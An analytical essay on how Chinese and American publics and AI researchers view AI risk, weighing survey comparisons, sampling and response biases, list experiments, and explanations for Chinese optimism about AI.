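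Rankings have a different weakness, because the result for AI depends on what people think of the other threats. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI as one of their three choices, but Republicans weren't necessarily more afraid of it. More than half of Democrats used a choice on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI. Similarly, the Chinese students might have ranked AI last because they were very worried about nuclear war.

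The 73% also covers risks other than loss of control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

### Which answers can be compared?

Because Corvino and Li borrowed American questions, their survey allows the closest comparisons.

| Question | China | US | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely cause of extinction | AI last (Corvino and Li) | AI last, at 4% (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | Close: nearly the same question |
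| Worry about AI in daily life | 31% worried (Corvino and Li) | 28% worried a fair amount or more (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | Close, but the answer options differ |
| Six-month pause | 35% for, 43% against (Corvino and Li) | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | Fairly close |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree (Corvino and Li) | 44% at least somewhat likely (YouGov, 2023) | Loose: agreement against likelihood |
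| AI will mostly harm people over 20 years | 9% (The Next Web, on 2019) | 47%, North America (The Next Web, on 2019) | Same question, but not about catastrophe |
| Existential risk from strong AI | 68% (Zeng and Sun, 2021) | No match | Not comparable |
| Concern about human survival | No match | 73% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) | Not comparable |

The Chinese students and American adults gave almost the same answers to the two most similar questions. AI came last as a cause of extinction in both surveys, and a slightly larger share of the students said they worried about AI day to day.

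Corvino and Li nevertheless concluded that the students were less worried about an existential threat than people in the US and Europe. Their best evidence is that 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten humanity, while 44% of Americans thought extinction at least somewhat likely. That gap is big enough to take seriously, but much of it could come from the wording, since Rethink Priorities got 22% from Americans when its question set a 50-year limit.

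Age probably has the opposite effect. Rethink Priorities found that older Americans were less likely to think there was any chance of extinction from AI. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 21% of adults under 30 picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. American students might therefore differ more from the Chinese students than American adults as a whole do.

The pause question is the best evidence of a difference in priorities. Americans supported a pause by two to one, while more of the students opposed it than supported it. Rethink Priorities told its respondents about the open letter and about technology leaders who disagreed with it, and surveyed them a year earlier, when the letter was still in the news. These differences between the surveys could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

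On regulation, 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The figures are similar, but the students' question didn't mention any drawback to regulation. Quinnipiac also found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. It would be useful to know how many people in China would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety.

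The answer currently depends on which surveys are compared. Americans seem four times as fearful as people in China if Quinnipiac's 73% is compared with the students' 17%, but about equally fearful if it is compared with Zeng and Sun's 68%. Neither comparison is sound, because the surveys differed in their questions, years and kinds of respondents.

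## How far can the survey gap be trusted?

People in China are almost certainly more favourable to AI than Americans, but the true gap could be much smaller than the published one. The people who answer online surveys in China may not be typical of the population. They may also agree too readily with survey statements, hide their real opinions, or understand the questions differently from Americans.

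### Who signs up for online surveys

In China, people who sign up for online survey panels don't look much like the general population. Gillespie and colleagues tried to match their samples to official figures for age, gender and region, but had trouble reaching older people in China. Over-65s made up 10% of the Chinese sample when they should have been 17%. The Chinese respondents were also more urban than the country as a whole.

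The Chinese sample matches the population much less closely on education. About 76% of respondents had a university education, but in China's 2020 census only about 15% of the whole population, including children, had been to college. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online respondents in emerging economies are commonly "better educated, as well as more urban, younger, and affluent". Ipsos gives a similar warning about its samples in China and several other countries, which it says reflect the more "connected" part of the population.

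Quotas don't completely fix this. For *Making the List*, a study of political trust in China, Nicholson and Huang (2022) set quotas to match the country's internet users, but the 1,602 people they reached were still younger and better educated. Internet surveys also can't reach people who are offline. By the official count, about 79% of people in China were online at the end of 2024, when Gillespie and colleagues were collecting their data.

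The skew in the Chinese sample probably makes China look keener on AI than it is, because across the 47 countries, people who were younger, richer or university-educated trusted and used AI more. The American sample was more representative of its population, so the bias should be smaller there.

The people missing from the surveys may be just as favourable, though. Someone in a village who has never used a chatbot may know AI only from upbeat reports on state television. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* cites Chinese research in which people who used more media tended to see more benefits in AI, except when AI mattered to them personally.

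The differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education, which is reassuring, but the control relies on the roughly 250 Chinese respondents without a university education. A retired farmer who fills in internet surveys is probably not typical of retired farmers, and no statistical adjustment can recover the views of those who don't take such surveys.

### A habit of agreeing

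Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, a habit called acquiescence. If it is more common in China than in the US, it would inflate the gap between the two countries in the Ipsos results, because Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and counts agreement as a favourable view.

Gillespie and colleagues asked "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI compare to the risks?" and offered answers ranging from the benefits outweighing the risks to the reverse. Respondents had no statement to agree with, but the gap was still 34 points, compared with over 40 in the Ipsos data. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, might explain some of the difference between the two surveys, but it can't easily explain the 34-point gap.

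Fewer than half of Ipsos' Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous. People who agree with everything should have agreed with that negative statement too.

In the 47-country study, most people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed that AI needs regulation, and most also agreed that there is already too much of it. A person might consistently hold both views if they want fewer but better rules, but the answers look a lot like acquiescence. China was not one of the countries where most people said there was too much regulation.

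Survey researchers have often found that East Asian respondents prefer the middle of a scale, while Americans are more willing to choose the ends. If that happened here, it would have pulled the average Chinese answer towards neutral and made the gap in averages look too small. The percentages are less affected because they combine "slightly" and "strongly" answers.

A habit of giving optimistic answers is harder to rule out than a habit of agreeing, because it would raise the ratings of AI's benefits and lower the ratings of its risks. Over 90% of the Chinese respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest. That might be their considered opinion, or they might tend to rate things favorably.

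### Would people admit to disliking AI?

The Chinese government promotes AI enthusiastically, so respondents can easily guess which answer it prefers. Preference falsification means giving an answer one doesn't believe because the true one seems risky or unwelcome. Researchers studying it in China have mostly asked about the Communist Party, often using a method called a list experiment.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to state it individually. Researchers split respondents into two groups at random. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally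 often, so any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% of people support Xi.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran list experiments in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. When asked directly in June, 94% of respondents said they supported Xi's leadership, compared with an estimated 65% to 70% in the list experiments. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 86% when people were asked directly and just over 50% in the list experiments. Only 8% said directly that fear of the consequences kept them from protesting, but the estimate from the list experiments was nearly 40%. On average, direct questions overstated support for the regime by 25 to 29 percentage points, about double the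 usual figure for autocracies. The true overstatement could be even larger, because people worried about online surveillance may be cautious in a list experiment too.

Other researchers have found much less concealment. In a face-to-face national survey from 2012–13, described in *Making the List*, Wenfang Tang's list experiment found only 4 points more distrust of the central government than direct questions did. Carter and her co-authors think Tang's method gave people too little anonymity. Some of the harmless statements were about facts that others could check, and interviewers in such surveys have seen people count the statements on their fingers. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several later list experiments, which estimated that 62% to 77% of people trusted or supported the national government or its leaders.

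Some of this spread could be chance. With 1,000 people in each group, and individual counts that typically differ from the average by about one statement, a list experiment has a margin of error of about 9 points.

These findings apply only partly to AI. Telling a pollster that AI's risks outweigh its benefits is not disloyal in the way that opposing Xi is. A list experiment in Beijing found that people censored themselves most on fundamental political issues and less on economic ones. Most questions about AI are probably more like the economic ones.

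Chinese respondents have also been willing to give unflattering answers about AI. Many told Gillespie and colleagues that AI worried them, and students at Tsinghua and Peking universities ranked surveillance as their top concern, a fairly bold answer in China. Nigerians were even more favourable to AI than people in China, so survey respondents can report very favourable views for reasons other than fear of the government.

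Candour is a bigger problem for questions about the government itself, such as whether existing AI safeguards are adequate, because calling them inadequate means criticising the state. If many respondents held back such criticism, public confidence in regulation is a weaker explanation for Chinese optimism than it seems.

### What people think the question means

People may think of apps when asked about AI, even without a prompt like Ipsos' phrase "products and services". In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 interviews that Gallup held in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025 to test questions for its World Poll. When interviewers asked what AI was, people generally described chatbots. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean any AI tool.

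Gallup replaced an abstract definition of AI, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, because it confused people more than it helped them. The new wording lists common uses and names specific tools, which differ by country. This makes the question easier to understand, but could also change its meaning slightly from one country to another. A Chinese version would presumably name DeepSeek, which many people in China see as a national success, whereas an American version would name ChatGPT. Some of the resulting gap might then reflect attitudes to the companies rather than to AI.

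Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many refused to choose. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but he also said "This thing is gonna kill us". On a net-benefit question he might well count as a supporter of AI. Gallup eventually asked separate yes-or-no questions about hope and worry.

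None of the 48 people were in China, so these interviews can't show what Chinese respondents have in mind.

Translation adds to the uncertainty. Gillespie and colleagues translated the questions back into English, which catches mistakes but not differences in what a correct word brings to mind. One of their items asks whether AI applications are "safe and secure to use". A translator could correctly render both adjectives as *anquan*, but an American might read the item as being about two things, accidents and hackers. This problem affects some questions more than others. "Benefits" and "risks" are ordinary words in both languages, so translation is unlikely to account for much of the net-benefit gap.

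### What 60 people in China can and can't show

Small surveys can be more detailed than large ones, but it is easy to read too much into them. For example, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, a study by researchers in Aachen, compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany. Its 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years included one that people would no longer be able to control it.

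The researchers sent the survey to people they knew and asked them to pass it on. A Chinese graduate student helped by sending it to friends, colleagues and family. Most participants were young and well educated. Forty-one of the 60 Chinese participants were women, compared with 21 of the 52 Germans.

The Chinese participants gave the statements an average value of about +20 on a scale from −100 to +100, and the Germans gave them about −12. The Chinese participants also saw more benefit and less risk. These averages combine hundreds of ratings, and the difference in value is too large to be explained by chance in who rated which statement. The large surveys also found a difference in the same direction. So the study is decent evidence that these two circles of acquaintances see AI differently.

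The survey can't show how large the difference between the two countries is, because friends of friends aren't a random sample of either population. The researchers argue that people who take part out of interest answer more thoughtfully than paid panel members. They may be right, but more thoughtful answers wouldn't make the sample representative.

The results for individual statements are much less reliable. Each person rated only 15 of the 71, so on average about 13 Chinese participants and 11 Germans rated each statement. On the statement that humans can no longer control AI, the Chinese participants' average risk rating was +7 and the Germans' was +70. This gap is weak evidence that people in China don't fear loss of control, because with so few raters each average could easily be off by 30 or 40 points, and a list of 71 statements will produce some large gaps by chance. The Germans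 also gave a risk rating of +83 to AI increasing social justice, which suggests that some of these numbers are noise or that people misunderstood the question.

After accounting for perceived risk and benefit, the researchers still found that the Chinese participants valued the statements more highly than the Germans did. Trust in government might explain this, as the researchers suggest, but so might a habit of giving positive ratings.

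They also cite Sindermann and colleagues (2022), who found that a Chinese sample accepted AI more than a German one but didn't clearly fear it less. If the same is true of China and the US, the net-benefit gap would be weak evidence of a difference in fear.

### How wrong would the surveys have to be?

A rough calculation helps to show whether these problems could make the gap disappear. The inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates.

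In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If the survey missed 30% of Chinese adults, which is more than the share of the population that is offline, and only 34.5% of those it missed held this view, the Chinese figure would fall to about 59% (70% of 69 plus 30% of 34.5). This assumes that the people it missed are half as favourable as those it reached, which would make them about as sceptical as Americans.

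If one in five favourable answers were insincere, and all of those respondents really thought the risks equalled or outweighed the benefits, the favourable share would fall from 59% to about 47%.

| Assumption about the Chinese survey | Favourable in China | Lead over the US |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 69% | 34 points |
| 30% of adults missed, and half as favourable | 59% | 24 points |
| The same, and one in five favourable answers insincere | 47% | 12 points |
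| The same, but three in ten insincere | 41% | 6 points |

The last row uses roughly the rate of insincere support for the regime that Carter, Carter and Schick found. Even if people in China were as guarded about AI as they are about the Party, which seems unlikely, they would still be slightly more favourable than Americans. The gap would close only if about four in ten favourable Chinese answers were insincere.

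Incomplete coverage alone could explain the whole gap only if the survey missed about 49% of Chinese adults and none of them were favourable. If the people it missed were half as likely to be favourable as those it reached, it would have to have missed almost all Chinese adults.

The calculation does not adjust the American figure. Some Americans may exaggerate their concerns about AI too, perhaps because complaining about it has become normal in their circles, which would make the real gap smaller still. A general tendency among Chinese respondents to give positive ratings would add to the errors in the table. Enough of these problems together could eliminate the gap, but they would all have to be large and nearly all point in the same direction.

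### Which claims hold up

There is good evidence that people in China are more favourable to AI than Americans are, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The published gap is 34 points, but a true gap of 15 or 25 would also fit the evidence.

The smaller differences are less reliable. An unusual sample or a modest difference in how people use rating scales could explain the 0.3-point gap that Gillespie and colleagues found in concern about particular harms.

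The finding that Chinese and US worry about AI has diverged since 2022 is more reliable than it might seem. Gillespie and colleagues recruited people the same way in both rounds, so a fixed bias in the Chinese panel should have shown up in 2022 too, when the two publics were equally worried. The finding could still be misleading if different kinds of people joined the panel in 2024, or if Chinese respondents became more guarded.

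Even if the net-benefit gap is accurate, it doesn't show that people in China are less afraid of an AI catastrophe. To test that, pollsters would need to ask about catastrophe directly, in both countries in the same month. They would visit randomly chosen households to include people who are offline. Respondents would enter their answers privately on a tablet.

The questions should separate the attitudes that existing polls mix together. One could ask respondents for the percentage chance that AI will kill most people or permanently escape human control by 2050. Another could ask what sacrifices they would accept to halve that chance, such as waiting five more years for better medical AI. Half the respondents could see each agree-or-disagree statement worded the opposite way, to show how much of the gap comes from a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say.

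A list experiment on a statement such as "AI will do people like me more harm than good" would show whether people in China hide doubts about AI, as they apparently do about the Party. It would be expensive, because getting the margin of error down to 4 points would require nearly 10,000 respondents in China.

Gallup's 2026 World Poll should help with part of this, since it covers awareness of AI, use of it and feelings about it in more than 140 countries. But the question about worry that Lau and Nugroho describe doesn't separate fear of catastrophe from fear of losing one's job.

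## Why might people in China be more favourable?

There are probably several reasons, and nobody seems to have tested them against each other. The best-supported explanations are that people in China have watched technology improve their lives for decades and that many trust the government to keep AI under control. Censorship and state promotion of AI probably contribute too. There is much less evidence for the popular theories that people in China are afraid of being left behind and that Western culture is unusually prone to visions of doom.

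### How much of the gap is peculiar to China?

About a third of the net-benefit gap that Gillespie and colleagues found reflects a general difference between emerging and advanced economies. More than half arises because people in China are keener on AI than people in most other emerging economies, so that part needs an explanation that applies especially to China.

Positive feelings about AI are common worldwide. Gallup found that adults with positive feelings outnumbered those with negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Explanations that depend on something unique to China, such as its political system, do not easily account for Nigeria, which was even more favourable.

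### Decades of rising incomes

For most of the past 45 years, new technology in China has come with better-paid work. Economic output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and Sheehan suspects that officials and many ordinary people came to expect that disruption would leave them better off. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* also links Chinese acceptance of AI to decades of visible improvement. The Star's *The East-West AI divide* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, quotes the technology writer Afra Wang on her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying above her apartment.

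If this explanation is right, people who are optimistic about technology in general should also like AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples about whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. This is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't show that rising incomes made people optimistic.

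Nigeria does not fit this explanation well either, because its output per person is lower than in 2014. Younger people also tend to be keener on AI than older people, although they have lived through less growth.

Wei attributes the gap among young people to different economic outlooks and job prospects, but the timing doesn't fit well. Sheehan describes a weak recovery in China after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, with young people unable to find jobs and employers cutting pay. Chinese worry about AI fell over roughly the same period. Long experience of growth could be a better explanation than current prospects.

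An ageing country may also welcome machines that fill vacant jobs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made this argument in an interview that the blog New Savanna (2026) summarised. But a national labour shortage is unlikely to reassure a graduate who can't find work. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, some office workers have reason to be calm because they work for the state, which may be slower to replace them.

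People in China also encounter AI in useful products. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, companies have built assistants into map and shopping apps, and medical chatbots help patients avoid hospital queues. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, told the *New York Times* that consumers feel these benefits while unemployment and inequality still seem remote (quoted in the longer version of the article at Torre News). But Americans became more worried about AI as more of them used it at work, so using AI doesn't reliably make people like it.

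### Trust that the government will step in

Some Chinese parents told the *New York Times* that they were comfortable giving their children AI toys because they believed the government wouldn't allow the models to produce anything harmful. *斯坦福调查显示* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Bloomberg offered a similar explanation. Bloomberg suggested that the two publics differ mainly over whether they expect to share AI's benefits and whether they think technology companies obey the government. In the US, only 31% trusted the government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

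This fits the finding that people in China are far more likely than Americans to call existing safeguards adequate. But people may instead assume that AI is well regulated because they already like it. Flanders and Nungsari found that confidence in institutions separated AI's supporters from its critics in only some of the groups they studied. They also discuss the possibility that people welcome AI because they distrust the humans it might replace.

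Chinese users don't always wait for official approval. In 2026, many rushed to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's phone or computer, despite repeated government warnings about its security.

### Promotion and censorship

The Chinese state promotes AI heavily and removes some criticism of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of research on public attitudes, attributes China's optimism at least partly to government and media narratives. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts China's story of AI as a national mission with the Western habit of presenting it as a risk. Its new evidence is 25 conversations with professionals, mostly about AI at work. The Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) reports that experts attribute Americans' skepticism partly to the lack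 of a clear public vision of AI's benefits.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) gives examples of the censorship. Authorities have removed articles arguing that China should allow foreign AI tools, and others warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. They also deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, and suspended her account after she criticised surveillance and a planned national internet ID. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes. State media have compared fears for taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines.

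Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that the quiet debate in China reflects "control, not consent". China has no independent trade unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West, and few campaigners who can openly challenge companies or the state. This explains the lack of visible opposition well, but it explains the polls less well, since someone can tell a pollster that AI is bad without joining a union. The shortage of campaigners could still affect poll answers, because fewer people would hear the case against AI.

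If censorship strongly shaped opinion, people should worry least about the most heavily censored subjects. The evidence is mixed. People can complain publicly about jobs and scams, and job loss was a leading worry in the 47-country survey. But the students at Tsinghua and Peking universities ranked surveillance first among AI risks, even though criticising it publicly is dangerous. They may be better than most people at getting around censorship.

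News about AI catastrophe does reach people in China. In September 2026, the state-run *Global Times* reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential Chinese social media account earnestly summarised an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

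Officials can still influence how people receive such warnings. According to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), China dismissed American warnings that September as "fearmongering". A reader in China could have seen both the prediction of disaster and a strong official signal not to believe it.

State media also publicise the polls themselves. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a short English-language item from the state news agency, quoted the 69% figure from Gillespie and colleagues. It suggested three possible reasons: practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change. All three are plausible, and the *New York Times* had given much the same list six months earlier. Xinhua's list left out censorship. The item appeared more than a year and a half after the poll, so it can't have influenced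 the result, but it shows that the result is useful to the government.

### National pride

When ByteDance released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in early 2026, some Hollywood writers and filmmakers feared for their jobs, while in China a hashtag about overseas praise for the tool became a top trend. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* connects this kind of pride to the "Century of Humiliation", the period from the Opium Wars onwards when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China. Chinese schoolchildren learn that countries that fall behind get beaten.

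People in China may take more pleasure in their country's AI progress because they remember it being behind. National pride alone wouldn't explain American pessimism, since American companies have led much of AI's development.

The Chinese company DeepSeek became a national success in late January 2025, just after Gillespie and colleagues had finished their survey, so the large gap they found came before that success. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people in China who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by about 4 points between 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek may have contributed to that rise, but most people in China were already favourable.

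### The "last bus"

People who give favourable answers about AI may still be anxious. In a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian argues that many people in China embrace AI because they are afraid of what will happen if they don't.

The argument starts with the economic reforms of the 1990s, when state companies that had faced little competition began losing money and the government let many shrink or close. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs. Many also lost the "work unit" that had provided their housing, medical care and pensions. Meanwhile, people in southern cities were getting rich from the same reforms.

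Officials described the changes as inevitable, and many people came to blame those who lost out for failing to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity may never get another. Qian applies this idea to later crazes. People rushed to learn English around 2000 and to code in the 2010s, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses.

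On this account, people who agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may simply mean that it is too important to miss. Qian cites survey results in which 95% were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. Qian also suggests that people may regard AI, like the reforms, as painful surgery that the nation needs even if some individuals suffer.

Other observers have noticed the same anxiety. Semafor says AI feeds an obsession with being left behind, and Chan said in an interview that people in China worry about not using AI enough. Even the official *Science and Technology Daily* saw the OpenClaw craze as a sign of this fear, and asked online platforms to stop telling people they would fall behind without AI.

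But Qian's case rests mainly on history and interpretation. It shows that fear could produce favourable answers, but not how often it does. The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. Sheehan uses China's decades of upheaval to explain why people were calm about AI. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, especially among people who did well from the reforms.

Some survey results don't fit well with the idea that fear is the main cause. Gillespie and colleagues asked about benefits and risks "for you personally", not whether AI was worth the hardship for China. The Chinese respondents were also far more likely to be optimistic and excited than worried. Some may have hidden their fear, but that explanation could be made to fit almost any result.

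A fairer test would compare Liaoning, a north-eastern province that suffered badly from the layoffs, with Guangdong in the booming south. If Qian is right, people in Liaoning should report more fear of falling behind than people in Guangdong with the same level of support for AI. Pollsters could also ask people whether they would still use AI if nobody else did.

### Is Western culture more afraid of machines?

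Qian's argument is about livelihoods, so it doesn't explain attitudes to extinction. Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn’t* accepts the "last bus" account but asks why fear of AI in China never seems to go deeper than fear of unemployment. It suggests that Chinese culture may be part of the answer.

Several writers have proposed cultural explanations. The openDemocracy essay contrasts a Western tradition of stories about machines that turn on people, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, with Chinese science fiction in which technology strengthens the nation or saves humanity. Bertrand's *What's left for us after AI?* (2026) argues that Westerners feel threatened because they regard intelligence as central to being human, whereas Chinese thought never has. Dreyer's *Whose AI Will Rule The World?* (2026) draws on the origins of Chinese writing to argue that Chinese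 civilisation is well suited to networks of machines.

These readings of books and films don't test public opinion, and counterexamples are easy to find. Bertrand himself quotes the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who thinks that giving AI human values could be "a suicidal mistake". In Zeng and Sun's survey, some Chinese respondents raised, in their own words, the possibility of machines enslaving or destroying humanity.

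The evidence also counts against a religious version of the theory, in which biblical ideas about the end of the world make people fear AI. Nigeria has tens of millions of Christians and was the most favourable country in the 47-country survey. Flanders and Nungsari found that religious, traditional countries were the most favourable group. This evidence is indirect, because being religious isn't the same as believing in an apocalypse.

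Old traditions also can't easily explain why Chinese and American worry about AI has diverged only since 2022. Comparing mainland China with Taiwan, which shares much of its culture but has a free press, would help separate the effects of culture from those of the state.

### The worries people do express

Jobs are the most obvious source of anxiety. In June 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the subject became a top trend online. Semafor reports that drivers also paralysed the city's robotaxis by repeatedly booking and cancelling rides. Sheehan heard the same story but could find no record of it, so it may be a rumour, or censors may have removed the reports.

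People also complain about deepfakes. A Chinese feminist group found tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes circulating openly on social media, and said its attempts to report the images had failed. The government is worried about people becoming dependent on AI companions, and has ordered companies to prevent this and banned virtual companions for minors.

Concern about jobs has grown among specialists as well. Sheehan asked roughly a dozen people who influence Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade by how much each worried them. Jobs came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Catastrophic risk was far behind both in 2026. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific", and the scientists who build AI may not share these policy specialists' views.

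## Do Chinese and American AI researchers disagree about the danger?

Chinese and American AI researchers may not disagree much on average. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, those who had studied in Asia gave a somewhat higher chance of human extinction from AI than those who had studied in North America. But nobody seems to have published a survey that asks researchers working in each country the same questions about catastrophe. The clearest difference is in who gives the warnings. In the US, the heads of leading AI companies are among those who do, while in China the warnings come mostly from senior academics and the directors of state-backed laboratories.

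### What machine-learning researchers expected, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports its 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 researchers and got 352 replies. Respondents were asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who took their first degree in China gave it an even chance of arriving within 28 years, compared with 76 years for those who took theirs in the US.

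People who expect AI sooner don't necessarily fear it more, though they have more reason to think about the dangers now. In 2016, the median survey respondent across all countries gave a 5% chance that the long-run result of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

The much larger 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. People who had studied in Asia still expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. The gap in 2016 was 44 years, but that was between Asia and North America alone.

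The 2023 results also include answers about danger by region:

| What respondents estimated | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Years until an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (2016) | 30 | 74 |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment (2023, median) | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the long-run result is extremely bad (2023, median) | 5% | 5% |
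| Chance that the long-run result is extremely good (2023, median) | 15% | 10% |

The researchers who had studied in Asia were more hopeful than the North Americans about an excellent outcome, but gave an equal or higher chance of disaster, depending on the question.

The difference between medians of 10% and 5% could be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose everyone in two groups says either 5% or 10%. If 51% of one group and 49% of the other say 10%, the medians are 10% and 5%, although the groups are almost identical.

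"Asia" is also a poor substitute for China, because it includes India, Japan and South Korea. The survey sorted people by where they took their first degree, so a researcher who studied in Beijing as an undergraduate and now works for Google in California counts as Asian.

Grace's *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, reports that people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. She argues that if more of them had responded, the results would have made AI look both closer and riskier. That assumes those who didn't respond think like those who did.

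Others think the survey makes researchers look too worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' view that dwelling on speculative scenarios distracts from the harms AI already causes. Grace's best reply is that the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject. The invitation didn't mention risk either, so probably few people took part because of an interest in it.

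A figure like 5% is harder to interpret. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the 2023 study, cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those shown examples of very unlikely events for comparison gave far lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but they could be prone to the same problem.

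In the 2023 survey, about 70% of respondents wanted society to put more effort into AI safety research. They disagreed about speed: 35% thought somewhat or much slower progress would be best for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current pace. Many researchers who see a real chance of extinction evidently don't want AI to slow down.

### Senior Chinese researchers in 2021

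The nearest Chinese equivalent is the 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun, in which most respondents saw strong AI as an existential risk and most also wanted to build it. Only 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, so the overall result is weak evidence of what experts think. But the survey included 63 people with honours from bodies such as the China Computer Federation and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory.

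Of these senior people, 72% thought strong AI posed a risk to human existence, slightly more than among all respondents. About 79% thought people should develop it, so at least half held both views. Their reasons for worry, much the same as those Western researchers give, included AI competing with humans for resources and people being unable to constrain its behaviour.

Very few thought the danger was close. Only 5% of the senior group expected AI to reach human level before 2030. Among all respondents, the most common estimate for the arrival of strong AI was 2050, followed by after 2120. Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later than scholars abroad did, the opposite of what AI Impacts found in 2016. The results may differ because the surveys reached different people. AI Impacts wrote to authors at elite international conferences, many of whom had left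 Asia, whereas Zeng and Sun mostly reached people through Chinese networks.

AI professionals in the survey were less likely than people in other fields to see an existential risk. The senior group was more worried than average, so expertise doesn't seem to make people consistently more or less worried.

### Newer surveys

These answers are out of date because they all predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

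A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Karanam presents this as a correction to headlines about extinction, but it is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Grace puts the survey's response rate at only 4%. The published figures combine all the countries, so they can't show whether researchers in China and the US differ.

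Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from American companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI designs a better one until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

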